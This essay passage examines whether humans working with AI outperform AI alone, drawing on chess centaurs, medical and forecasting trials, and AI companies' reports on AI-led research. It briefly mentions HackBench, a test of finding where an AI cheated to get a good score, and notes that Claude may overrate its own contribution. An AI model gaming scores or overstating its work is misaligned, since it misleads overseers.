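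The people on winning teams did not have to be great chess players. Krakowski and colleagues compared how the same people did in ordinary and freestyle tournaments and found no correspondence between their results. A review by Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, relates this to skills such as choosing, configuring and tuning the programs. It also cites Kasparov's view that a player who coordinated several programs well could make up for weaker chess. This supports the team version, since the person added something the programs lacked. But freestyle rules did not limit the computers an entrant could use, so some teams may have won because they had more computing power than the programs that entered alone.

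The computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared the quality of the moves instead of the results. His University at Buffalo study, *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), covered 850 freestyle performances and about as many by programs playing alone in the same years. He evaluated the moves with Stockfish 4, a strong program released in 2013, and used three measures: how often a player chose Stockfish's top-ranked move, the average error per move by Stockfish's evaluation, and the same error scaled to allow for looser play when one side is well ahead.

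Freestyle players produced most of the performances that best matched Stockfish's moves, with 8 of the top 10, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. They fell slightly short of the programs on the two error measures. Regan traced this to one set of test matches in which programs made especially small errors. Programs in those matches had more thinking time than the freestyle players, with two hours for their first 40 moves.

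The mixed result could also arise if people rarely overruled their programs but made serious errors when they were wrong to do so. Someone who agrees with Stockfish more often but loses as much per move on average must lose more on each disagreement. Regan's counts of top places cannot confirm this explanation, because they don't give averages for each group. They do suggest that the teams' advantage was worth some years of machine progress, since the 2005–2008 teams kept their lead on matching moves when Regan added programs from the following five years.

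### Correspondence chess runs out of wins

Correspondence chess provides a longer record. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets players use programs, and in its *World Championship 29 Final*, which began in 2015, they had 50 days for every ten moves. Serious contenders have much the same programs and databases, so while games still had winners, much of the difference between players came from what the people added.

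Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd world championship in 2022, describes such additions in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023). In one game he reached a position from a published opening guide, which recommended castling. The programs of the time also recommended it, because it led to an endgame with an extra pawn. But that endgame was a draw, since the other side could block the dark squares. Edwards had prepared a rook move that led to a different, winning endgame. The programs could not calculate far enough ahead to find this out, but a person who understood the two endgames could work it out.

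Edwards writes that everything changed when neural-network programs arrived. He won the world final with a score of +2, meaning two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with a score of +12, before computers mattered. Edwards reports that strong events now regularly end without a single win.

Results from other finals show a steady decline in between. Marjan Šemrl won six games and lost none in ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final*, and Aleksandr Dronov won three and lost none in the 29th. A Chess.com obituary, *Alexander Dronov, 1946-2023, three-times World Correspondence Chess Champion*, explains that winning had come to require proving a 3600-rated program wrong. The best human players are rated a little above 2800 on the Elo scale, which measures chess strength. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 800 below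 an opponent is expected to score about one point in every hundred games.

| Final | Years | Champion | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1965–1968 | Hans Berliner | +12 |
| 24th | 2009–2011 | Marjan Šemrl | +6 |
| 29th | 2015–2018 | Aleksandr Dronov | +3 |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | Jon Edwards | +2 |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | Ten joint champions | +1, by forfeit |

Even some of the few remaining wins did not come from better play. In the US Chess forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, one member noted that only the last-placed player in that final had won or lost more than two games. The member checked a couple of that player's losses with Stockfish and found that the final positions were equal.

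Nobody won a game on the board in the 33rd final. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025), an official ICCF document, records 126 draws and 10 wins, all awarded because Dronov died during the event. He had already drawn six of his games. His ten remaining opponents each received a win, and the extra half-point made them joint world champions. The 34th final began in December 2024. By August 2026, 54% of its games had finished, "unfortunately all in draws!", according to the following year's report (Tani, 2026).

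### What the draws can and cannot tell us

The draws do not prove that people no longer contribute anything to a chess team, because chess may be a draw whenever both sides play well enough. Databases called tablebases give the correct result for every position with up to seven pieces, but none covers the starting position. If the game is a draw, and programs now play well enough never to lose from the start, then no team can beat them, even if its human member finds better moves than the program does.

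Correspondence results also compare one team with another, so every game could end in a draw whether people contributed a great deal to both sides or nothing to either. A better test would match a team against the same program playing alone. Games would start from positions that favour one side, and each competitor would play both sides of every position. Better play could then affect the score even if the normal starting position is a draw.

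One of Edwards's games from the final he won shows how a human contribution can fail to affect the result. He saw that he would have a winning attack if he could induce his opponent, Sergey Osipov, to advance a particular pawn far enough. After 37 moves of manoeuvring, the pawn had moved part of the way. Edwards believed he could force it further, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have made the game a draw under the rules of chess. He tried something else and drew anyway. By his account, the programs could not have found the plan. This is one player's judgement of his own game, but if he is right, the human was still contributing after wins had almost disappeared.

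In either case, Brooks's inequality no longer holds in chess, because a team can only draw with the machine. If the cause is a ceiling on how well anyone can play, the inequality may still hold in research or engineering, where better work is nearly always possible. It is more likely to fail there too if people stopped being useful to their chess programs well before play reached that ceiling.

### An artificial centaur

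Shoresh and Loewenstein tested this by building centaurs from programs weak enough to win and lose regularly, so that draws would not hide the difference between good and bad partnerships. Maia, a neural network trained only on games between people, played the human role. It picks the same move as a person more than half the time, and the version they used plays at about the level of a strong amateur. Its partner was Leela, a network that learned chess only by playing against itself. Neither looked ahead before choosing a move.

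When Maia and Leela proposed the same move, the team played it. When they disagreed, a third program, the manager, chose between their moves. Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish, using 500 opening positions and taking each side once. A win counted as one point and a draw as half a point. These are the average scores per game when Maia and Leela were about equally strong:

| Player or team | Score |
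|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team with an expert manager | 0.48–0.50 |
| Team with a trained manager | 0.54 |
| Team with an oracle | 0.80 |

The expert manager was a newer version of Stockfish, which picked whichever proposed move it rated higher. Making it stronger hardly helped the team. At its strongest setting, it would have scored 0.94 playing alone, but it raised the team's score only to about 0.50. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that it judged each move as if an expert would play the rest of the game, and so chose moves that Maia and Leela could not follow up.

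The trained manager did better with much less knowledge of chess. Its input was the position on the board, without the proposed moves, and nobody taught it the rules. For each disagreement in training, Shoresh and Loewenstein played the game out once from Maia's move and once from Leela's, and used the results to teach the manager which partner's move to choose in which kind of position. They found that the network had learned to pay more attention to pieces under attack, but found no sign that it was predicting the partners' moves. Choosing well between partners may therefore require some knowledge of the subject, but not more than the partners have.

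The oracle simulated the rest of the game against the actual opponent after each proposed move, then picked the move that led to the better result. No real player could do this, because it requires knowing in advance how the opponent will reply. But the oracle's score shows how much the team could gain from better choices between the same two partners. The trained manager achieved a little over a third of that gain.

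Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia as it was and replaced Leela with three successively stronger versions, each facing a Stockfish opponent of about its own strength. With the first of these, both the expert and the trained manager still made the team better than Leela alone, though by less than before. With the two strongest versions, neither manager improved on Leela alone. The oracle still found large gains in every team, though it chose Maia's move only occasionally. The weaker partner could therefore still help, but its contribution had shrunk to a few important moves that neither the expert nor the trained manager could pick out.

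### When one partner keeps improving

In this experiment, the weaker partner still had an advantage in some positions after the managers could no longer identify them. This is likely whenever one partner keeps improving, for simple arithmetic reasons.

Suppose a person and a program disagree 1,000 times, and the person has the final decision. When the program's move is the worse one, the person correctly overrules it 60% of the time. When the program's move is the better one, the person wrongly overrules it 10% of the time. Suppose also that a good decision to overrule gains as much as a bad one loses. If the person's judgement stays the same while the program improves, the balance changes like this:

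| Share of disagreements in which the program is wrong | Good decisions to overrule | Bad decisions to overrule | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 50 | +250 |
| 20% | 120 | 80 | +40 |
| 10% | 60 | 90 | −30 |
| 1% | 6 | 99 | −93 |

Once the program is wrong in fewer than one in seven disagreements, the person makes the team weaker, even if they are no worse at chess than before. To break even when the program is wrong 1% of the time, the person would have to cut the rate of wrongly overruling it from 10% to about 0.6%. The person could most easily avoid doing harm by never overruling the program, but would then add nothing to the team.

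Ciancarini and Pareschi describe the same situation in general terms, calling the person an "asymmetric error channel" who has fewer and fewer chances to improve the machine's decision but just as many to spoil it. They think people can still contribute at a higher level, such as by setting objectives, choosing tools or handling exceptions, much as they moved from playing chess to managing programs in the freestyle years. In chess, the rules fix the objective and leave only the tools to choose, whereas people in a company or laboratory have far more to decide at that level. However, machines can also get better at choosing tools, so moving up a level does not guarantee people a lasting advantage.

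Shoresh and Loewenstein did not test people, and their managers could only choose between two moves. A person working with a chess program can question it, try out its suggestions and come up with a third option, so the team might still benefit when the partners are more unequal in strength. Maia also played far below grandmaster level.

There is independent evidence that even superhuman programs have blind spots. Shoresh and Loewenstein cite chess puzzles that people can reason out but very strong programs find difficult. They also cite an experiment with the board game Go, in which researchers trained a network that could beat a superhuman program, even though people could easily beat the network. A person who knew of blind spots like these could be valuable in the rare positions where those weaknesses matter.

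But the experiment did not require the second opinion to come from a person. Maia supplied the human style of play, and another program managed the team. Shoresh and Loewenstein also mention work that combined several different programs to tackle the difficult puzzles. If the benefit comes from having partners who make different mistakes, developers can try to build that variety into the machine. The team version of the amplification argument needs people to contribute something that machines cannot supply for one another, and the chess evidence offers no clear example of that.

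### How fast chess players have improved

Chess players also learn from programs and then play better without them, which is a form of intelligence amplification. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) analysed more than 11.6 million decisions by top players to measure how much their play has improved.

They expected a burst of improvement in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet arrived, and another in the late 2010s with neural-network programs. Instead, the quality of play mostly rose steadily over four decades, among players of all ages. Only the youngest top players improved markedly in the late 1990s, probably because they had better access to computers and chess knowledge. The neural-network programs had not yet significantly affected the best players, although they had almost eliminated wins in correspondence chess.

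In unaided chess, the share c of each machine gain that passes through to people seems to have been small in recent years. Top players had access to programs far stronger than themselves, but showing a player the best move does not explain how to find the next one.

Better teaching might raise that share. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment in which Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, for concepts that do not appear in human games. They taught some of these to four elite grandmasters, using positions that illustrated each one, and the grandmasters then did better. Four people are too few to show how much could be learned this way. The method also starts from concepts already in the program, so on its own it can help people catch up with the program but gives them no obvious way to overtake it.

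## Doctors, forecasters and other experts working with AI

Chess has fixed rules and a limit on how well anyone can play. Medicine and forecasting are more open-ended, because a doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order, and a forecaster has to decide which facts matter. People may therefore have more to add to a machine's work in these fields than in chess.

Testing whether a person and an AI do better together than either does alone requires scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. A study without an AI-alone score can show that the person does better with the AI (augmentation), but not that the two together outperform both the person and the AI alone (synergy).

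### Hundreds of experiments

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported scores for people alone, AI alone, and the two together. It measured differences in standard deviations so results from different tasks could be compared. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the two working alone.

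That average combines two opposite results. Where people were the better partner, the team beat both partners, by an average of 0.46. Where the AI was better, the team fell 0.54 below it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for different tasks. These are its results for two of them, in per cent correct:

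| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Perfect choice between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird images | 81 | 73 | 90 | 95 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | 88 |

The last column gives the calculated score of someone who always knew which partner to believe, assuming the two made their mistakes independently. Participants achieved almost two thirds of the possible gain with birds, but with hotel reviews they would have scored higher by accepting every answer the AI gave.

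Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it. Luck may also be part of the explanation. Someone who tells fake reviews from real ones correctly 55% of the time does little better than chance. When such a person is right and the AI is wrong, the person has usually made a lucky guess, which nobody can learn to recognise in advance.

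This is a problem for the team version of the amplification claim, because more tasks become like the hotel reviews as AI improves, even if people get no worse at them.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which writes text or makes images, and had AI agents find and read the papers. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. Only 171 of the comparisons also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

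The rest of the comparisons therefore cannot test the team version. The 171 that can may be unusual, and their results vary widely. *AutoAnalysis* also accepts only peer-reviewed papers, which often test models that are outdated by publication. But if the 2024 pattern holds, newer and stronger models should make synergy harder to achieve.

### Diagnosis with and without a doctor

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half could use OpenAI's GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Graders gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored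 92%.

The comparison favoured GPT-4 in two ways. The researchers had refined the instructions they gave it, while the doctors had to write their own. Clinicians had also chosen and summarised the facts of each case beforehand, which is a large part of diagnosing a real patient. Even so, doctors gained almost nothing from having GPT-4 available, although it diagnosed better than they did. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the trial did not test any of the proposed explanations for this, such as poor prompting or doctors dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

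Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to fix the problem by changing how doctors and AI worked together. Seventy doctors pasted each case into a customised version of GPT-4. Some read its analysis before forming their own view. Others answered first, then gave the AI their answers, and it summarised where the two agreed and disagreed, with comments on each point. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they went first and 85% when the AI did. The AI alone scored 87% in the preprint's results section and 90% in its abstract. Neither group's score differed significantly from that of the AI alone.

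The new workflow therefore produced clear augmentation and closed most of the gap, but it did not produce synergy. The trial had no group that pasted cases into an ordinary chatbot, so it cannot separate the effect of the written comparison from the effect of giving the AI the full case. Doctors did better on the final diagnosis and next steps when the AI went first. This may be because the AI did not always form an independent opinion when it went second. It was instructed to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggest that those answers influenced it.

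A larger trial in April 2026, with a much stronger model, extended *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). The study used 100 cases based on real requests from general physicians for a specialist's advice. Each of 101 physicians wrote management plans for six cases: two without AI, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions in advance, so a plan lost points both for harmful recommendations and for leaving out useful ones.

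Access to AI improved doctors' plans, but the assisted doctors still scored below leading models working alone. When doctors consulted GPT-5.4, they exchanged fewer than two messages with it per case on average and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. The scoring may be somewhat hard on doctors, since many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which they may not have seen as part of the job.

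Wu and colleagues also calculated that if the doctors had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have beaten both the doctors and GPT-5.4 as the doctors had used it. This is the best evidence in these trials that doctors still know things the AI leaves out. But it does not show that the combined plans would beat GPT-5.4 at its best, because a doctor who asks a brief question may get a less complete answer than the model could give.

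The Swedish mammography trial was much larger, with about 106,000 women, and took place in ordinary screening. Gommers and colleagues published its results in The Lancet in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to a January 2026 report by ecancer.

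For patients, this trial is more useful evidence than any score on written cases. But it doesn't settle the team version, because it had no AI-alone group. The radiologists improved on the AI if it would have found 77% of the cancers alone, but made the result worse if it would have found 85%. Including an AI-alone group would have meant leaving some women's scans without any radiologist.

### Forecasters against bots

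Forecasting has a different gap in the evidence. The site Metaculus runs contests in which professional forecasters and AI programs, or bots, put probabilities on the same future events. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the score of a team of bots against a team of professionals in every round so far:

| Round | Professionals' average lead per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
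| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

Points depend on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a lead of 20 points is like giving the right answer a 61% probability when the other team gives it 50%, and a lead of 0.26 points is like giving it 50.13%.

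The fall from 20 to 0.26 somewhat exaggerates the trend because it starts from the professionals' best round. They led by an average of about 14.5 over the first four rounds. Metaculus notes that the bots showed no clear improvement in those rounds, and that the true gap may have been about 15 points throughout. Almost all the narrowing therefore appeared between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. The summer lead is far too small to distinguish from chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion from a separate test against superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

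The best individuals have held on longer. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and in summer four did.

Metaculus compared a team of people with a team of bots in spring, but not a team containing both. The scoring rule itself suggests that such a team could now do well. Suppose the professionals give an event probability p, the bots give it q, and a mixed team uses the average. If the event happens, then

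ln((p + q) / 2) ≥ (ln p + ln q) / 2

Whether or not the event happens, the mixed team therefore scores at least as well as the average of the two separate scores, and better whenever the forecasts differ. For example, if the professionals forecast 80% and the bots forecast 50%, the mixed team's forecast is 65%. It beats that average by about 3 points if the event happens and about 10 if it does not.

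To achieve synergy, though, the mixed team must beat the better side, which is ahead of that average by half the gap between the two. With the summer gap of 0.26, disagreement would have to add only 0.13 points per question, but with the 2025 gap of 20, it would have had to add 10. Synergy from simple averaging is therefore easiest when people and machines are about equally good. If the bots keep improving, a mixed team can give the professionals' forecasts less weight, but then the professionals contribute less.

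Some evidence suggests that the professionals and the bots make different mistakes. In spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. Differences among bots can also help when they work as a team. The best single bot that spring scored 4.5 points below the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored about 2 points below. Adding many weaker bots hurt the team's score, and in summer a team of all 274 finished 12 points behind.

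### Why teams fall short

People can overrule good advice or accept bad advice. The physicians in the April 2026 trial mostly erred by leaving out useful recommendations. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) found clear evidence that people also accept bad advice. It re-examined experiments in which 1,621 people received a program's advice and an explanation but could not reply. On every question where the program was wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it, because the advice led some of them away from answers they would otherwise have got right.

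These teams achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain that a perfect choice between person and program would have brought, much like the trained manager in the chess experiment. Telling people to trust AI more, or to trust it less, doesn't solve the problem because it reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. On some tasks, people also varied almost as much in how willing they were to defer as in their judgement. Someone who defers readily will look skilled or careless depending on whether the AI is usually right.

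A third danger is that people who rely on AI stop practising and lose the skill they need to check it. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) lists this among the causes of failure in human–AI teams. One-hour trials like those of Goh and Everett are too short to detect it, and *AutoAnalysis* does not establish what happens to skills in the long run. Skill loss could also make AI assistance look better. If doctors who have used AI for years do worse without it, the difference between their assisted and unassisted scores grows, although the team has not improved.

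According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), an essay in the medical journal JAMA argued that physicians reviewing an AI's work may sometimes make it less accurate. Test scores from the trials on written cases support this, but they are weaker evidence about patients who describe their symptoms badly or leave something out.

### What helps

Feedback seems to help people learn when to trust a program. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found a tentative link between synergy and telling participants whether their answers had been right. Synergy was positive when participants received both this feedback and the AI's explanations, but negative when they received explanations without feedback. These effects would partly cancel out, which may be why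 explanations seemed to make no difference in the original analysis. But the comparison is between different studies, so other differences between them could explain the result.

Conversation may help as well. Riedl and Weidmann also analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with an AI. Working alone, people got 55.5% right, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 71%, and the small model Llama-3.1-8B got 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's scores by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama by 16. Both kinds of team did better than either partner alone, and people improved even on questions the AI could not solve by itself.

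This is synergy with an AI that was better than the average participant, so the 2024 pattern does not always hold. But the participants were not experts, and both models are now old. Some of the gain may also have come from giving the AI more attempts at a problem during the conversation, and another program could do that too.

The people who did best alone were not always those who did best with AI. People got more from the AI if they were better at working out what information it had, though they were no better at solving problems alone. If people can learn this skill, training might recover some of the performance that human-AI teams now lose. The training would have to be updated for new models, because an accurate idea of what information one model has may be wrong for the next.

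Dividing the work avoids some of these difficulties, because a person who handles a separate part of the task does not have to judge every answer the AI gives. In *AutoAnalysis*, teams that divided the work showed more synergy than teams that did not. The 2024 meta-analysis had found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average result was positive but could have been due to chance. It is also unclear how long people will remain better than AI at the parts they are given.

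Answers from doctors and AI can also be combined without anyone choosing between them, so the result doesn't depend on a doctor knowing when to defer. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, made by people and AI systems for over 2,100 written cases. Groups containing both were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only AI, because people and machines made different errors that partly cancelled out. This is the clearest medical example of synergy here, though each doctor only contributes an opinion to the group and doesn't direct it.

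As in chess, machines may supply this variety for one another. Wu and colleagues had AI models review and combine one another's medical advice. This did not always help, and the gains depended on a strong final reviewer. But models reviewing another model's work did 2.6 percentage points better on average than models reviewing their own, and teams that mixed models from different companies did better than a single company's models checking themselves. Developers can therefore already get some of the benefit of a second opinion without adding a person.

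## AI research done by people and AI together

Researchers at AI companies use their latest models to help build the next ones, so in this field amplifying people and improving machines are the same activity. If people working with AI do this research better than AI does alone, working together is the fastest way to superhuman intelligence for as long as that advantage lasts.

### Co-improvement

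Two researchers at Meta want developers to aim for this partnership instead of trying to automate AI research completely. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, call it co-improvement. In self-improvement, people build a system that then improves itself without them. In co-improvement, they keep working with the AI on every later version, and their own knowledge and abilities grow along with it. The proposal covers each stage of research:

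| Stage | What people and AI would do together |
|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Set goals, find current failures and suggest unexplored directions |
| Building benchmarks | Decide what to test, write the tests and refine them |
| Finding methods | Think up new algorithms, network designs and training data |
| Designing experiments | Plan what to run and what to compare it with |
| Running experiments | Write the code and carry out the steps |
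| Analysing errors | Study successes and failures, with AI covering large numbers of cases |

People and AI would also work together on safety methods, computing systems and writing up results. Models became good at coding after developers put a lot of effort into training them for it, and Weston and Foerster expect the same to happen with collaboration. They want developers to write benchmarks for collaboration and train models to do well on them.

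Weston and Foerster expect co-improvement to be faster because AI can't yet do all the research itself and because people and AI are good at different things. Many past advances combined new data with a new method. For example, ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, made possible the success of AlexNet, a neural network for recognising images. Researchers found such combinations only after many dead ends, and a capable AI collaborator should shorten the search. They also expect co-improvement to be safer, because people who take part in every round can see what is changing and steer it. An autonomous system with a badly specified goal might pursue it without anyone noticing.

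No experiment in the paper compares the speed of the two routes, and the argument about speed holds only while AI cannot do the whole job. Weston and Foerster expect AI to surpass people at every task eventually, and they expect successful co-improvement to produce a system that can improve itself. They still want people to remain "a necessary, but maximally augmented" part of all decisions. Once AI can do the research alone, however, people will be necessary only if someone decides they should be. Co-improvement is therefore a proposal for reaching self-improving AI, and it needs a further rule to keep people involved afterwards.

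### How much human direction helps

Weston and other researchers later tested what people add to one part of AI research, the creation of benchmarks. In Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), *Aligning Autoresearch*, Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 wrote sets of ten research tasks for AI agents. Muse Spark and a weaker model then attempted the tasks, and Muse Spark used the results to revise them, for ten rounds. A useful benchmark has to be hard for current models, so low scores were good. The easiest way to get low scores is to write impossible tasks, so AI judges checked each version for errors and feasibility.

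In some runs a person gave one sentence of direction about what to test. In others a person wrote a detailed specification and chose the source material. Li and colleagues gave the best version from each run to Claude Opus 5, which had played no part in making it. Claude scored 98.0 out of 100 on the benchmark that Muse Spark had made without any direction. These are its scores on the others:

| Subject of the benchmark | One sentence of direction | Detailed direction |
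|---|---|---|
| Judging whether authors have answered a reviewer's criticism | 83.1 | 65.9 |
| Avoiding research ideas that have already failed | 90.7 | 84.4 |

Detailed direction made a much larger difference to Muse Spark's own score on the first subject, lowering it from 84.4 to 43.5. With no direction, it had scored 90 on its own benchmark. Telling the agent what to test therefore helped only a little, and most of the benefit came from expert advice on how to test it.

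The comparison with undirected work is weak because it rests on a single run in which the agent also chose its own subject. The detailed specifications also came with selected sources, which may explain part of the specifications' effect. Another experiment avoids both problems. Li and colleagues ran five rounds on a benchmark about bugs that quietly make AI training worse, then split the run into two copies. One continued with a person's advice and the other without it, and the advice led to a harder benchmark. They expect the value of human direction to change as models improve.

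They also trained agents to work better with people through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for good results. A program simulated the human user. A second kind of training rewarded clear writing, using criteria matched to the judgement of human experts. Another of their tests, HackBench, asks agents to find places where an AI has cheated to get a good score. Current agents did not do this well enough to remove the need for human checking.

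Training AI agents with simulated users could make human partners more useful or less necessary. An agent that asks good questions can make more use of what a person knows. But an agent that understands vague requests needs less direction, and a program that could imitate an expert's advice well enough might eventually replace the expert.

### The part that people still do

A simple formula gives the effect of automating part of a job. Suppose a project takes one year, and AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast. The rest still takes 1 − p of a year, and the accelerated part now takes p/s. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

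speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. However large s becomes, the speed-up cannot exceed 1 / (1 − p):

| Share of the work that AI accelerates (p) | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | None |

If people do the remaining work, it takes up a growing share of the project's time as AI gets faster. When AI does 90% of the work (p = 90%) at 100 times the speed, the 10% left to people takes up 92% of the time. For any p below 100%, human speed limits the project once AI is fast enough. At 100%, that limit disappears, and the research becomes the machine-only loop that the returns parameter describes.

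People can be necessary to a project because they do the part that limits its speed, without becoming any more capable themselves. If a very fast AI does 99% of the work (p = 99%), a researcher may finish nearly 100 times as many projects a year while doing the remaining 1% no better or faster than before. The team outperforms AI alone because AI cannot finish a project without the researcher, but this would be true even if the researcher's part took no research skill, such as signing a form.

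The formula treats the work as a fixed series of steps, but researchers can change what they work on. If AI makes experiments easier to run, they can choose projects that need many of them. The share p also has to be a share of the time that the work used to take. Counting lines of code instead can be misleading, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that has little value. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses that engineers are less than twice as productive when AI writes 90% of their code.

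According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code, and the company called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. Because the company knows where the constraint is, it also knows what to automate next.

### What the companies report

AI companies publish measures of how much research AI does, but none is a direct estimate of p. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed letting the public track how much of the research AI performs, how well AI agents are overseen and how companies divide their computing power. Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

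*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains how Anthropic determined that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and separate copies of Claude rated the work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In February, Claude had led less than 1% of the work. By August, over 90% was at the level of collaboration or higher, but none was fully autonomous.

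People and AI therefore collaborated on at least 64% of the work without Claude in the lead. This is close to what Weston and Foerster describe, though they want models trained specifically for it. The 26% isn't a value of p, because it doesn't measure the time saved and a person may still have to supervise work that Claude leads. Another weakness is that Claude rated its own contribution. If it tends to overrate its part, the 26% is too high, although a constant bias would not explain the rise since February.

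OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, measures how often agents complete the tasks that researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

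Doubling an AI agent's success rate can save only a modest amount of time. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the person does the task from the beginning. With a 23% success rate, delegation takes 2.8 hours on average. With a 46% success rate, it takes 2.1 hours, which makes the person about 1.4 times as fast as working alone. An agent that always succeeded would make the person six times as fast, since explaining and checking would still take half an hour.

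Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, so these tasks are not a random sample of research. An earlier OpenAI report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), found that over six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked.

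According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026), Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of AI capability kept rising at a steady rate. The formula would predict this if coding was never the main constraint. AI could also have helped keep the rate steady if progress would otherwise have slowed.

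By the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors. That definition includes the kind of partnership that Weston and Foerster offer as an alternative to recursive self-improvement.

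Faster work by researchers also doesn't necessarily speed up AI progress by the same amount, because experiments need computing power. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as roughly a fortyfold gain and guesses that about fivefold would be enough. Under the formula, doubling the pace takes a fortyfold gain if labour makes up 51% of the original time and a fivefold gain if it makes up 63%. The gain required therefore changes greatly with a fairly small change in labour's share.

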